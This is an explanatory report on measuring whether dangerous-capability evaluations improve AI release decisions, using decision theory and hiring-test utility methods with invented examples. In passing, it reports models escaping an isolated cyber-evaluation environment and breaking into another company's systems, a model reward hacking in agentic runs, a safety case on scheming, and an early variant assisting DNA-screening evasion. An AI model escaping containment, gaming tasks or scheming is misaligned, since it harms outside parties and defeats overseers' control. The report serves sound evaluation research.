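# Assessing whether a dangerous-capability evaluation improves release decisions for AI models

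## What does it mean for an evaluation to improve a release decision?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help a person perform, a seriously harmful task, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests on their own models and let outside groups and government institutes run others, often in the weeks before a launch. The results feed into a release decision, which is the choice to release a model, release it with added safeguards or to fewer users, or withhold it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several intermediate options, including gradual release, gated access, and hosted access, where people use the model on the developer's servers without receiving a copy.

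*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a model's skill as dangerous if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Even an impressive skill might not do this. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment is little help to someone who has no centrifuges. Evaluators therefore have to decide which users they are worried about, and what those users already have, before they can learn much from a score.

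### A biological and a cyber example

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the flagship model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, got access about three weeks earlier. One of its tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work. A variant of the model with its biological filters switched off scored about 61%, excluding questions it refused, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score therefore measures what the model knows, not what an ordinary user could get out of it.

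Question-answering tests also don't directly measure whether a model helps people make a virus. An uplift trial measures this more directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. CSIS describes one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A second trial tested mid-2025 models with 153 participants in a real laboratory and found no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work.

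Evaluators often test a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks by giving it code that contains a flaw and asking it to exploit the flaw to retrieve hidden text. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how easily this kind of test can go wrong. If the training data included the flaw, the model may simply remember the answer. If evaluators cut off the internet so that the model cannot look it up, the test no longer resembles a real attack.

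OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes internal evaluations of Astra, then an unreleased model. After these evaluations, OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest level on the scale. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

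### How developers tie results to releases

Words like "Critical" come from the safety frameworks that large developers publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks. In such a commitment, the developer agrees to take a stated step if a model reaches a stated capability threshold.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is fairly explicit about how evaluation results affect release. Google defines Critical Capability Levels, each the minimum capability a model would need to create a path to severe harm. It runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a level, and sets alert thresholds that the model should cross before reaching it. Google considers a model that reaches none of these levels acceptable to deploy. If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google may release it to outside users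 only if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable and that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secure enough. For that judgement, Google also considers how widely it will deploy the model and what other public models can already do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's announcement of this version explained that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability could introduce new ones. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing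 frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release to the public.

Evaluation results determine developers' actions less strictly than the if-then form suggests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more open-ended, and in it Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries, and the median score was 18%. It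 found that the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, including pauses, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do.

That vagueness makes it hard to measure what an evaluation is worth. To say that an evaluation improved a decision, one has to know what the developer would have decided without it.

### Improvement is a comparison

An evaluation improves release decisions if, given everything else the developer knows, the developer's choices lead to a smaller average loss with the evaluation than without it. The loss includes both the harm from models that should not have been released and the benefits people forgo when a developer withholds a safe model. Gekker and colleagues add that an over-strict test may also erode the trust evaluators need when a real danger turns up.

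A developer deciding without the new evaluation usually still has scores from earlier tests and some experience of how the previous model behaved in public. Even a very accurate test can add almost nothing if this older evidence already supported the same conclusion.

Decision theorists call the improvement from an evaluation its value of information, which is the fall in expected loss from choosing after seeing the result instead of before. It equals the lowest expected loss the developer can reach by choosing now, minus the average of the lowest expected losses reachable after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same measure to advice that an AI system gives a human decision-maker, and two of its points also apply to evaluations. First, the measure assumes that the person uses the information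 as well as possible, which people often fail to do. Second, the relevant value is usually that of the new signal combined with what the person already knows, not that of the signal alone.

A good evaluation only has to improve release decisions on average. It will sometimes lead a developer to withhold a safe model. The developer would have done better without the test in that case, but the test may still be well worth having.

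### One hundred invented models

This table gives a numerical example with an invented evaluation and invented models. A model counts as harmful if releasing it under stated conditions would cause harm above a stated level, and as safe otherwise.

| | Evaluation flags it | Evaluation passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful models | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe models | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

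The base rate is the share of candidate models that are harmful, here 10 in 100. Sensitivity is the share of harmful models that the evaluation flags, 8 out of 10 or 0.80. Specificity is the share of safe models that it passes, 81 out of 90 or 0.90. The selection ratio is the share of candidates that the developer releases, which depends on the developer's policy. If the developer releases every model that passes and no others, the ratio is 0.83. If it has room for only 50 launches and fills them all, the ratio is 0.50 regardless of the evaluation results.

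Sensitivity is the chance that a harmful model is flagged, and specificity is the chance that a harmless model passes. A developer knows the result and needs the chance that the model is harmful. Of the 17 flagged models, 8 (47%) are harmful, and of the 83 that pass, 2 (about 2.4%) are harmful. Before the test, every model had a 10% chance of being harmful, so both results are informative, although a flagged model is still about as likely to be harmless as harmful.

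A harmful model can pass an evaluation if the evaluators fail to draw out what it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt.

Whether the table shows an improvement depends on what the developer would have done without the evaluation. If it would have released all 100 models, following the evaluation prevents the release of 8 harmful models but also withholds 9 safe ones. If it would have withheld all 100, following the evaluation allows the release of 81 safe models but also 2 harmful ones. The evaluation is equally accurate in both cases, but the gain is fewer harmful releases in the first and more safe releases in the second.

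The base rate is easy to confuse with the harm rate, which evaluators publish far more often. The harm rate is the share of one model's outputs or trials that are harmful under a given test. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% for "reward hacking", which means that the model, working as an agent, cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. That figure describes one model, so it doesn't show what share of models are harmful. A low harm rate also doesn't make a model safe. A model that gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 10,000 would do so about 1,000 times in ten million conversations.

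A threshold connects the two quantities. In an example about attacks on infrastructure, Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at code that spreads through a network and does damage 10% of the time. An evaluator who adopts that rule measures this rate for each model and uses it to flag or pass the model. The 10% in the rule is unrelated to the 10% base rate in the table.

### When no result would change the action

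An evaluation has no decision value if every possible result leads to the same action. The developer pays for the test but releases the same models under the same conditions, so the same harms and benefits follow.

An evaluation does not improve a release decision if its result cannot change that decision, as when management will not move a launch whatever the test finds. The table contains a less obvious case. Suppose that releasing a harmful model causes 100 times the loss of withholding a safe one (a loss ratio of 100), and that the only options are to release or withhold. Releasing the 83 models that pass causes a loss of 200 units, because 2 of them are harmful, while withholding them causes a loss of 81. The developer should therefore withhold the models that pass as well as those flagged, which is what it would have done without the test. The evaluation does not improve the decision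 here, even though it catches eight harmful models in ten. If 1 model in 100 were harmful, the result would change the best decision. The evaluation's useful range is the range of base rates for which this is true.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of the result for a different setting, in which a firm has already deployed an AI agent to conduct live job interviews. The firm pays human raters to score samples of the agent's work, and it can respond to a bad score only by repairing the agent. Proposition 1 concerns a firm whose repairs cannot depend on the scores, because it has no capacity for repairs or because it fixed the schedule in advance. Evaluation then leaves the expected loss from failures unchanged, however many interviews the raters watch, so the net value of the programme is minus its cost.

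In their proof, the loss depends only on how reliable the agent is and what repairs the firm makes. Scoring interviews does not change the agent's reliability, and by assumption it does not change the repairs, so the expected loss is the same with or without scores. If the firm instead uses the scores to choose its repairs, and chooses well, the value of the scores cannot be negative, because the firm could always ignore them. The value is zero when the best repair is the same whatever the scores are.

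The same argument applies to a release decision, with releasing, restricting or withholding a model in place of repairs, and whether the model is harmful in place of reliability. But the argument assumes that running a test changes nothing outside it, so that a useless test wastes only its fee. AI developers can no longer take that for granted. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

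Zhang and Esposito also show how the value of a finding depends on what the firm can do about it. Suppose exactly one of two possible faults is real and carries a loss of 10, and each repair costs 1. If the firm can make only one repair, it gains 4 on average by guessing and 9 if it knows which fault is real, so the knowledge is worth 5. If it can make both repairs, it gains 8 without knowing which fault is real, so the knowledge is worth only 1. Similarly, a test that identifies which models need strong safeguards should be worth less to a developer that can cheaply put them on every model.

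They could not test Proposition 1 with their 2,611 scored interviews, because the firm evaluated throughout and left no unevaluated period or group to compare. The agent's change log also has no entry that cites an evaluation finding. They recommend that firms record which finding prompted each change at the time they make it. An AI developer could also write down its intended release decision before it opens the results.

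An evaluation's value to the release decision must also outweigh the money and effort it takes. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) weighs an evaluation's informational value against its burden on the developer and suggests a less effective but lighter test where the two are clearly out of balance. The lighter test may be enough for a model that plainly fails simplified versions of a task, because such a model is unlikely to manage the real one.

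### Naming the decision before designing the test

Evaluators should therefore identify the decision before they design the test. The first step in Gekker and colleagues' method is to find out who will use the results and which decisions depend on them.

Their running example has a decision-maker who must allow or refuse the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. They first ask whether the result will be the sole basis for the decision, and whether experts will interpret it or a system will turn it into a verdict automatically. They assume that experts will interpret it, and that the decision-maker is concerned with the coming year and one jurisdiction. Each answer reduces what the test has to cover. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the test doesn't need a nuclear scenario. If the decision-maker is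 concerned only about insiders, there is little reason to test whether the model can scout a target from outside, because an insider already knows the network. The test still needs to cover movement from one machine to the next inside the network, which is where the 10% threshold comes from. They want everyone to agree on the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute over it does far more damage once the scores are in.

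*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) illustrates the problem with not naming the decision. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals of their own. The reviewers compared it with Google's framework and the published documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. If it was research, then by the argument above it had no value for that release, however good the work was.

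### Other things evaluations are good for

An evaluation that has no value for a release decision can still be very valuable in other ways. For example, one of SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra asked the model for help in evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. An early variant with the filters off refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The finding led to a repair, much as in Zhang and Esposito's model, and it could have been valuable even if OpenAI was never going to withhold the model. Whether that gain counts as an improvement to the release decision depends on how finely one divides the options. If "release with the refusals fixed" was a separate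 option from "release as it stands", the finding changed the decision.

Barnett and Thiergart list uses of evaluations that are less tied to any single release. Evaluations add to the basic science of how capabilities develop, can warn society about jobs that AI is likely to automate, and give governments shared reference points for debating regulation. These uses involve other decision-makers, such as legislatures, so a test that is useless to the developer may still change a legislator's mind. Timing alone can also determine which decisions a test can inform. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on each new release and publishes the scores, with 78 model reports so far. A score that arrives after a model's release cannot change the decision to release it, but it can still help customers choose between models and inform the decision about the next release.

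## How does the share of models released limit what a test can add?

If a developer will hold back very few models, even an accurate test can prevent little harm. Psychologists studying hiring worked out the arithmetic of this problem in the 1930s, and much of it applies to AI models.

### Taylor and Russell's method

When H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell worked at Western Electric, a telephone equipment manufacturer, employers judged a hiring test by its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and how well they later did the job. This was usually between .20 and .50. Textbooks converted it into an "efficiency" figure, 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the validity coefficient. On this measure, a test with a validity of .50 was only 13% efficient, and one with a validity of .20 only 2%.

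Taylor and Russell argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (1939) that these figures made useful tests look nearly worthless. The efficiency figure describes how closely a test predicts each person's performance. An employer mostly wants more good workers among the new hires than before, which is easier to achieve.

Their method starts from a scatter plot with test scores along the bottom and job performance up the side. They assume that the two follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each has a bell-shaped curve and together they form an oval cloud of points that narrows as the correlation rises. A vertical line through the cloud shows the pass mark. The employer hires everyone to the right of it, so its position sets the selection ratio. A horizontal line separates satisfactory workers from unsatisfactory ones. The success ratio is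 the share of the people hired who turn out to be satisfactory.

Three numbers determine the success ratio: the share of people who would be satisfactory without the test, the selection ratio and the validity coefficient. Taylor and Russell calculated it for hundreds of combinations and printed the results in eleven tables. In their main example, half of the present employees are satisfactory, the test has a validity of .50 and the employer needs only the best 30% of applicants. Of the people hired, 74% will be satisfactory. The figure would be 50% with a worthless test and 100% with a perfect one, so the test that the textbooks rated as 13% efficient achieves almost half of the possible improvement. If the employer takes only the best 10%, the success ratio rises to 84%.

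The selection ratio can matter more than the quality of the test. Taylor and Russell point out that a test with a validity of .50 is more useful to an employer hiring 20% of applicants than a perfect test is to one hiring 65%.

### One thousand invented models

The method can be applied to AI models by treating "satisfactory" as "safe" and assuming that the developer withholds the models with the most dangerous scores. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 candidate models are harmful, so the base rate is 5%.

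Taylor and Russell's table for 95% satisfactory gives the safe share of releases directly, but it rounds to the nearest percentage point, which is too coarse when all the answers lie between 95% and 100%. Their table for 5% satisfactory is more helpful because it also gives the share of harmful models among those the developer withholds. The oval cloud looks the same after a half-turn, so the corner with the best workers and the highest scores has the same proportions as the opposite corner. At a validity of .50 with 5% withheld, the entry is .24, so 12 of the 50 withheld models are harmful.

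| Validity coefficient | Models withheld | Harmful models caught | Safe models withheld | Harmful share of releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .00 | 50 | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 5.0% |
| .50 | 50 | 12 | 38 | 4.0% |
| .90 | 50 | 32 | 18 | 1.9% |
| .50 | 100 | 19 | 81 | 3.4% |
| .90 | 100 | 43 | 57 | 0.8% |

Here, a validity of .50, which would be respectable for a hiring test, lowers the harmful share of releases only from 5.0% to 4.0%, and most of the harmful models are still released. Withholding another 50 models blocks seven more harmful ones and 43 more safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the loss ratio, which the method does not include.

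The invented evaluation from the previous section would flag 40 of the 50 harmful models and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A developer that withheld all 135 would release 865 models, of which 10 (1.2%) would be harmful. In Taylor and Russell's terms, this evaluation has a validity of about .80, well above the hiring tests they had in mind. But an ordinary correlation calculated from the same results, with each model coded as flagged or passed and as harmful or safe, would be only about .45. The tables are meant to be used with the .80 figure, which describes the underlying scores. Looking up .45 instead would make the evaluation seem much weaker than it is.

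Suppose now that the developer will withhold only 50 of the 135 flagged models. If the evaluators report only "flagged" or "passed", the developer has to choose among the flagged models at random, and about 15 of the 50 it withholds will be harmful. If they also report the scores, it can withhold the 50 models that score as most dangerous, and 25 of those will be harmful. Scores are therefore more useful than verdicts to a developer that is reluctant to withhold models.

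### When a developer releases nearly everything

Taylor and Russell write that when an employer has to accept practically every applicant, a test is "of no use, no matter what its validity". Better information about the applicants does not change whom the employer hires.

A developer cannot catch more harmful models than it withholds. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are harmful and the developer withholds 20, then at least 30 of the 980 releases are harmful, or 3.1%, even with a perfect test. If it withholds 10, the figure is at least 4.0%, about the same as when it withholds 50 using the test with a validity of .50. With a perfect test, though, the developer would not withhold any safe models in either case. In Taylor and Russell's table for 50% satisfactory, an employer that hires 95% of applicants can raise its success ratio only from 50% to 53% with a perfect test.

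This limit follows from counting alone, so it holds for any distribution. It makes a high release rate a problem when harmful models outnumber those the developer is willing to withhold. If only 1 model in 100 is harmful, a developer with a perfect test should release 99%.

AI developers have historically been close to Taylor and Russell's extreme case. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, was the first major language model since GPT-2 in 2019 whose developer delayed its general release for fear of disrupting society, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Between those two models, the industry settled on releasing models with added safeguards, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes.

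That practice lets an evaluation add more than the release rate suggests. A developer that releases every model may still use a test to decide which ones need strict safeguards, and the relevant selection ratio is then the share of models released without them. If the developer put strict safeguards on the 135 flagged models and released all 1,000, the ratio would be 0.865 instead of 1. The benefit would also depend on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented serious harm from only half of the harmful models they covered, flagging 40 harmful models would be worth about as much as withholding 20.

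### Putting a value on each release

The success ratio treats all satisfactory workers as equally good and all unsatisfactory ones as equally bad. This is crude for hiring, because an outstanding engineer may be worth far more to a firm than a barely adequate one. It is even cruder for AI models, because a model slightly above the stated level of harm counts the same as one that could help start a pandemic.

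Personnel psychologists dealt with this objection by replacing the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory with a continuous measure of value. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis* (2001), trace the standard formula to Brogden, who published the basic version in 1949, and to Cronbach and Gleser, who added the cost of testing in 1965. Applied to models, the Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula is:

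Average gain per released model = r × SD × φ(z)/p − C/p

Here r is the validity coefficient, SD is the standard deviation across candidates of the value of releasing a model, p is the selection ratio, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the pass mark, and C is the cost of testing one candidate. In this formula a higher score means a better expected outcome, so a dangerous-capability score has to be reversed.

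The formula comes from two steps. First, if the expected outcome rises in a straight line with the score, a model that scores one standard deviation above average has an expected value r × SD higher than average. Second, if scores are normally distributed and the developer releases the highest-scoring models, their average score is φ(z)/p standard deviations above the average of all candidates. Multiplying the two gives the gain per released model over releasing the same number at random. The testing cost is divided by p because the developer tests 1/p candidates for each one it releases.

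The multiplier φ(z)/p captures the effect of the selection ratio:

| Share released | Multiplier |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.16 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.03 |

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the usual selection ratio in hiring between .30 and .70. A developer that releases 95% of its models is far above that range. It would gain less than a quarter as much per release from the same test as an employer that hires 70% of applicants would gain per hire.

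Suppose that the value of a release has a standard deviation of $100 million, the evaluation has a validity of .50, and testing costs $1 million per candidate. A developer that releases 30% of its models gains about $55 million per release after testing costs. If it releases 95%, the gain falls to about $4.4 million.

Releasing nearly everything limits what a test can add, but by less than the multiplier seems to imply, because a developer that releases 95% of its models makes a smaller gain on each of many more releases. With 1,000 candidates, the total gain before testing costs is about $17.4 billion if 30% are released and $5.2 billion if 95% are. The total is also $5.2 billion if only 5% are released, because the bell curve has the same height at both cutoffs. Screening out the worst 50 models is therefore worth as much in total as picking out the best 50, compared in each case with releasing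 the same number at random.

SD is the hardest input to estimate. According to Cabrera and Raju, this problem kept the formula from practical use until Schmidt and colleagues proposed a method in 1979. They asked supervisors to put a money value on the work of an employee at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles. On a normal curve, the 15th and 85th percentiles are each about one standard deviation from the 50th, so the average of the two differences in value gives the estimate. Supervisors often disagree widely about these values, but both this method and the older tables remain in use. R-universe's software package *Utility Analysis Methods for Personnel Selection* (2026) implements both.

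SD can matter more than validity. In one of Cabrera and Raju's examples, where the employer hires 40% of applicants in both cases, a procedure with a validity of .25 gains $7,243 per hire in a job where SD is $30,000, while one with a validity of .65 gains only $3,139 where SD is $5,000. By the same logic, a mediocre evaluation of a capability that could cause enormous harm may be worth more than an excellent evaluation of a minor one.

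A dispute over American employment testing shows how much the answer depends on these inputs. John Hunter estimated for the US Department of Labor that employers would gain about $80 billion a year if the public Employment Service referred applicants in order of their scores on an ability test. He used a validity of .5, an SD equal to 40% of wages and a multiplier of 1.76, for selecting 1 applicant in 10. Multiplied together, these give a 35% gain in output per worker. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Economic Claims* reviewed his calculation and preferred a validity of .2, an SD of 20% and a multiplier of 1.40, for selecting about 1 in 6, which give a gain of 5.6%.

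They then questioned the selection ratio. Most applicants the service doesn't place find work some other way, so a ratio of 9 in 10 may be more realistic for the labour market as a whole. The multiplier then drops to 0.20 and the gain to 0.8%. Their final range was $1.5 billion to $10 billion, and they were reluctant to publish even that range because dollar figures give such estimates "a false precision".

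### Where hiring and model releases differ

An employer usually has a certain number of jobs to fill. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) treats selection as picking a fixed number of the best applicants, and contrasts this with Taylor and Russell's line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. When the number of places is fixed, somebody gets the job even if all the applicants are poor.

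Developers normally judge each model against a threshold rather than choosing a fixed share of models to release. In *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), for example, the developer releases any candidate that passes a set number of tests, however many other candidates also pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases the threshold on how bad each kind of error would be and how likely the model was to be unsafe before testing, and doesn't mention a limit on the number of releases. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

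The difference matters most when the candidates change. Suppose that the number of harmful models among the 1,000 doubles from 50 to 100, and that the evaluation has a validity of .80. If a developer always withholds the worst 50, the harmful share of its releases rises from 2.6% to 6.8%. If it instead withholds every model flagged by the running example, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, that share rises only from 1.2% to 2.4%, because the developer withholds 170 models instead of 135. With an absolute threshold, the selection ratio results from applying the policy and can fall when the models get more dangerous. Taylor and Russell's tables still describe what happens at each ratio, but the developer can't know which ratio applies until it has tested the models.

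The percentages in the first table are better read as probabilities for a single model, or as averages over a very long series of releases, because no developer chooses among 1,000 frontier models. If a developer has ten candidates, and each has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, there is a 60% chance that none of them is harmful and the test has nothing to catch. Averaging over a long series is also difficult, because Taylor and Russell assume that new applicants resemble present employees, while each generation of AI models is more capable than the last. The share of past models that proved safe may therefore be a poor guide to the next generation.

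The formula's straight-line assumption also fits badly when the outcome is whether a model is harmful. In the 1,000-model example with a validity of .50, a model with an average score has about a 3% chance of being harmful. The chance rises to 9% at one standard deviation above average in danger and 23% at two, so each step adds more risk than the last. The best-fitting straight line would predict about 8 harmful models among the 50 with the most dangerous scores, whereas Taylor and Russell's table gives 12. The straight-line formula can therefore understate what the test achieves for a developer that withholds only the models with the most dangerous scores.

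Assuming that values are normally distributed could cause much larger errors. Schmidt and colleagues estimate the SD by asking about the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles. If 5% of models are harmful, the models at all three points are safe. If the safe models are also about equally valuable, the estimated SD is close to zero, and the formula gives almost no value for an evaluation that prevents catastrophes. Asking about the worst 1% instead would capture the catastrophes, but the answer would be largely guesswork, since developers have little experience of such cases and a single disaster could outweigh the value of all the other releases.

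A cautious developer needs to know whether a test predicts more reliably at high scores or at low scores, and even a correct validity coefficient doesn't show this. *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* (Allred, 1991) illustrates the problem with two invented sets of 1,000 people, both with a validity of .65. In the first set, high scorers all perform well, while low scorers may perform well or badly. In the second, low scorers reliably perform badly, while high scorers may perform well or badly. An employer that badly wants to avoid failures should prefer the first test, because the high scorers it hires will all perform well.

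In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a result that looks safe is the equivalent of a high score in hiring. These evaluations may resemble Allred's second test, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, while one that fails may be incapable or may just have had poor tools, as GPT-4 Turbo did in Barnett and Thiergart's example. The errors would then be concentrated among the models the developer releases. Neither Taylor and Russell's tables nor the utility formula would reveal this, because both use a single correlation for the whole range of scores.

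Danger and usefulness also tend to go together in AI models, which complicates ranking candidates from worst to best. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. The skill that made the model valuable to them also made it dangerous to release widely. Some of the most valuable safe models may therefore be among those with the most alarming scores, and withholding them could lose more value than withholding safe models at random.

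Finally, a withheld model, unlike a rejected applicant, can still do harm inside the firm, because it usually stays on the developer's computers, where staff may go on using it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Catching the 12 harmful models in the first table therefore prevents 12 harmful public releases, but it may not prevent all the harm those models could do.

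## When does acting on the evaluation beat always releasing or always withholding?

An evaluation can be informative and still lead to more wrong decisions than ignoring it would. Clinical psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s with tests for rare conditions. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) pointed out that clinicians can often predict very accurately from the base rate alone, so a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate does. They complained that published studies almost never reported base rates, which made it difficult or impossible to tell whether most tests met this standard.

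### Fewer mistakes than calling every model safe

Their condition is easy to derive. If p is the base rate, a developer that calls every model safe is right about a share 1 − p of them. A developer that follows the evaluation is right about p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity. The second figure is larger when

p/(1 − p) > (1 − specificity)/sensitivity

The left side is the base-rate odds, the number of harmful models for each safe one. On the right, 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate, the share of safe models that the evaluation flags. The inequality holds when the evaluation flags more harmful models than safe ones.

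In the running example, the right side is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. The evaluation therefore improves the share of correct decisions only if there is more than one harmful model for every eight safe ones, which means a base rate above about 11.1%. The table of 100 invented models has a base rate of 10%, just below that threshold. The evaluation classifies 89 of those models correctly, while calling every model safe classifies 90 correctly.

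Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, gives an example from the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. When 45% of people had the condition, one cutoff on a scale classified 82% of people correctly, while assuming that nobody had it was correct for 55%. When only 16% had the condition, the same cutoff classified 74% correctly, while assuming that nobody had it was correct for 84%. A stricter cutoff only matched that 84%.

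### Adding the costs

Few people would choose to release all 100 models. Doing so gives one more correct decision than following the evaluation, but it releases ten harmful models instead of two. Counting correct decisions treats releasing a harmful model and withholding a safe one as equally bad.

To include the costs, let L be the loss ratio and take the cost of withholding one safe model as 1, so that releasing one harmful model costs L. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected loss of each policy is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by its cost:

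| Policy | Expected loss per candidate model | With the running example's figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always release | p × L | 100p |
| Always withhold | 1 − p | 1 − p |
| Follow the evaluation | p × (1 − sensitivity) × L + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) | 20p + 0.1(1 − p) |

The value of the evaluation is how much acting on it lowers the loss compared with always releasing or always withholding, whichever has the lower loss. If acting on it doesn't lower the loss, the value is zero, because the developer can ignore the result.

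| Base rate | Always release | Always withhold | Follow the evaluation | Value of the evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0 |

At a base rate of 1%, releasing every model and withholding every model cause almost the same loss, and following the evaluation reduces that loss by about 70%. The developer should be willing to test each candidate as long as testing it causes no more than 0.69 times the loss from withholding one safe model.

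At the other two base rates, the evaluation's value is zero only because the developer can ignore the result. A developer that has promised to release every model that passes and withhold every model that fails does worse with the evaluation than without it. At a base rate of 0.1%, its loss per candidate is 0.02 higher than if it released everything, and at 5%, it is 0.15 higher than if it withheld everything.

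### The useful range

Comparing the policies in pairs shows where the evaluation starts and stops being useful. Following it has a lower loss than always releasing when the base-rate odds are above

(1 − specificity)/(sensitivity × L)

and a lower loss than always withholding when the odds are below

specificity/((1 − sensitivity) × L)

The first limit is Meehl and Rosen's condition with the false-positive rate divided by the loss ratio. In the running example, the limits are odds of 0.10/80 = 0.00125 and 0.90/20 = 0.045, or base rates of about 0.12% and 4.3%.

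The likelihood ratio explains why the evaluation doesn't change the decision outside these limits. This ratio is the probability of a result if the model is harmful divided by its probability if the model is safe. For a flag it is 0.80/0.10, or 8, and for a pass it is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the base-rate odds of harm by this ratio gives the odds that a model with that result is harmful. With a loss ratio of 100, the developer should withhold any model whose odds of being harmful are above 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%.

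At a base rate of 0.1%, a flag raises the probability that the model is harmful to about 0.8%, which isn't enough to justify withholding it. At a base rate of 5%, a pass lowers the probability to about 1.2%, which is still too high to release the model. In either case, the result would have to be stronger evidence to change the decision.

Changing the loss ratio moves the useful range without changing its width, if width means the upper odds divided by the lower odds. That figure is the likelihood ratio for a flag divided by the likelihood ratio for a pass, which is 36 here whatever the costs are:

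| Loss ratio | Useful range of base rates |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% to 82% |
| 10 | 1.2% to 31% |
| 100 | 0.12% to 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.012% to 0.45% |

The more a developer fears releasing a harmful model, the rarer harmful models must be for a pass on this evaluation to justify release. At a base rate of 1%, the evaluation is very valuable to a developer with a loss ratio of 100 but no help to one with a loss ratio of 1,000. To help the second developer at that base rate, the evaluation would need a higher sensitivity, so that fewer harmful models pass.

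### Moving the pass mark

These limits assume a fixed pass mark. If the evaluation gives a score, the developer can choose a mark to suit its costs. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the rule for the best mark, which engineers worked out in the 1950s for detecting electronic signals. In this report's terms, the developer should withhold a model when the likelihood ratio of its score is above

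(1 − p)/p × 1/L

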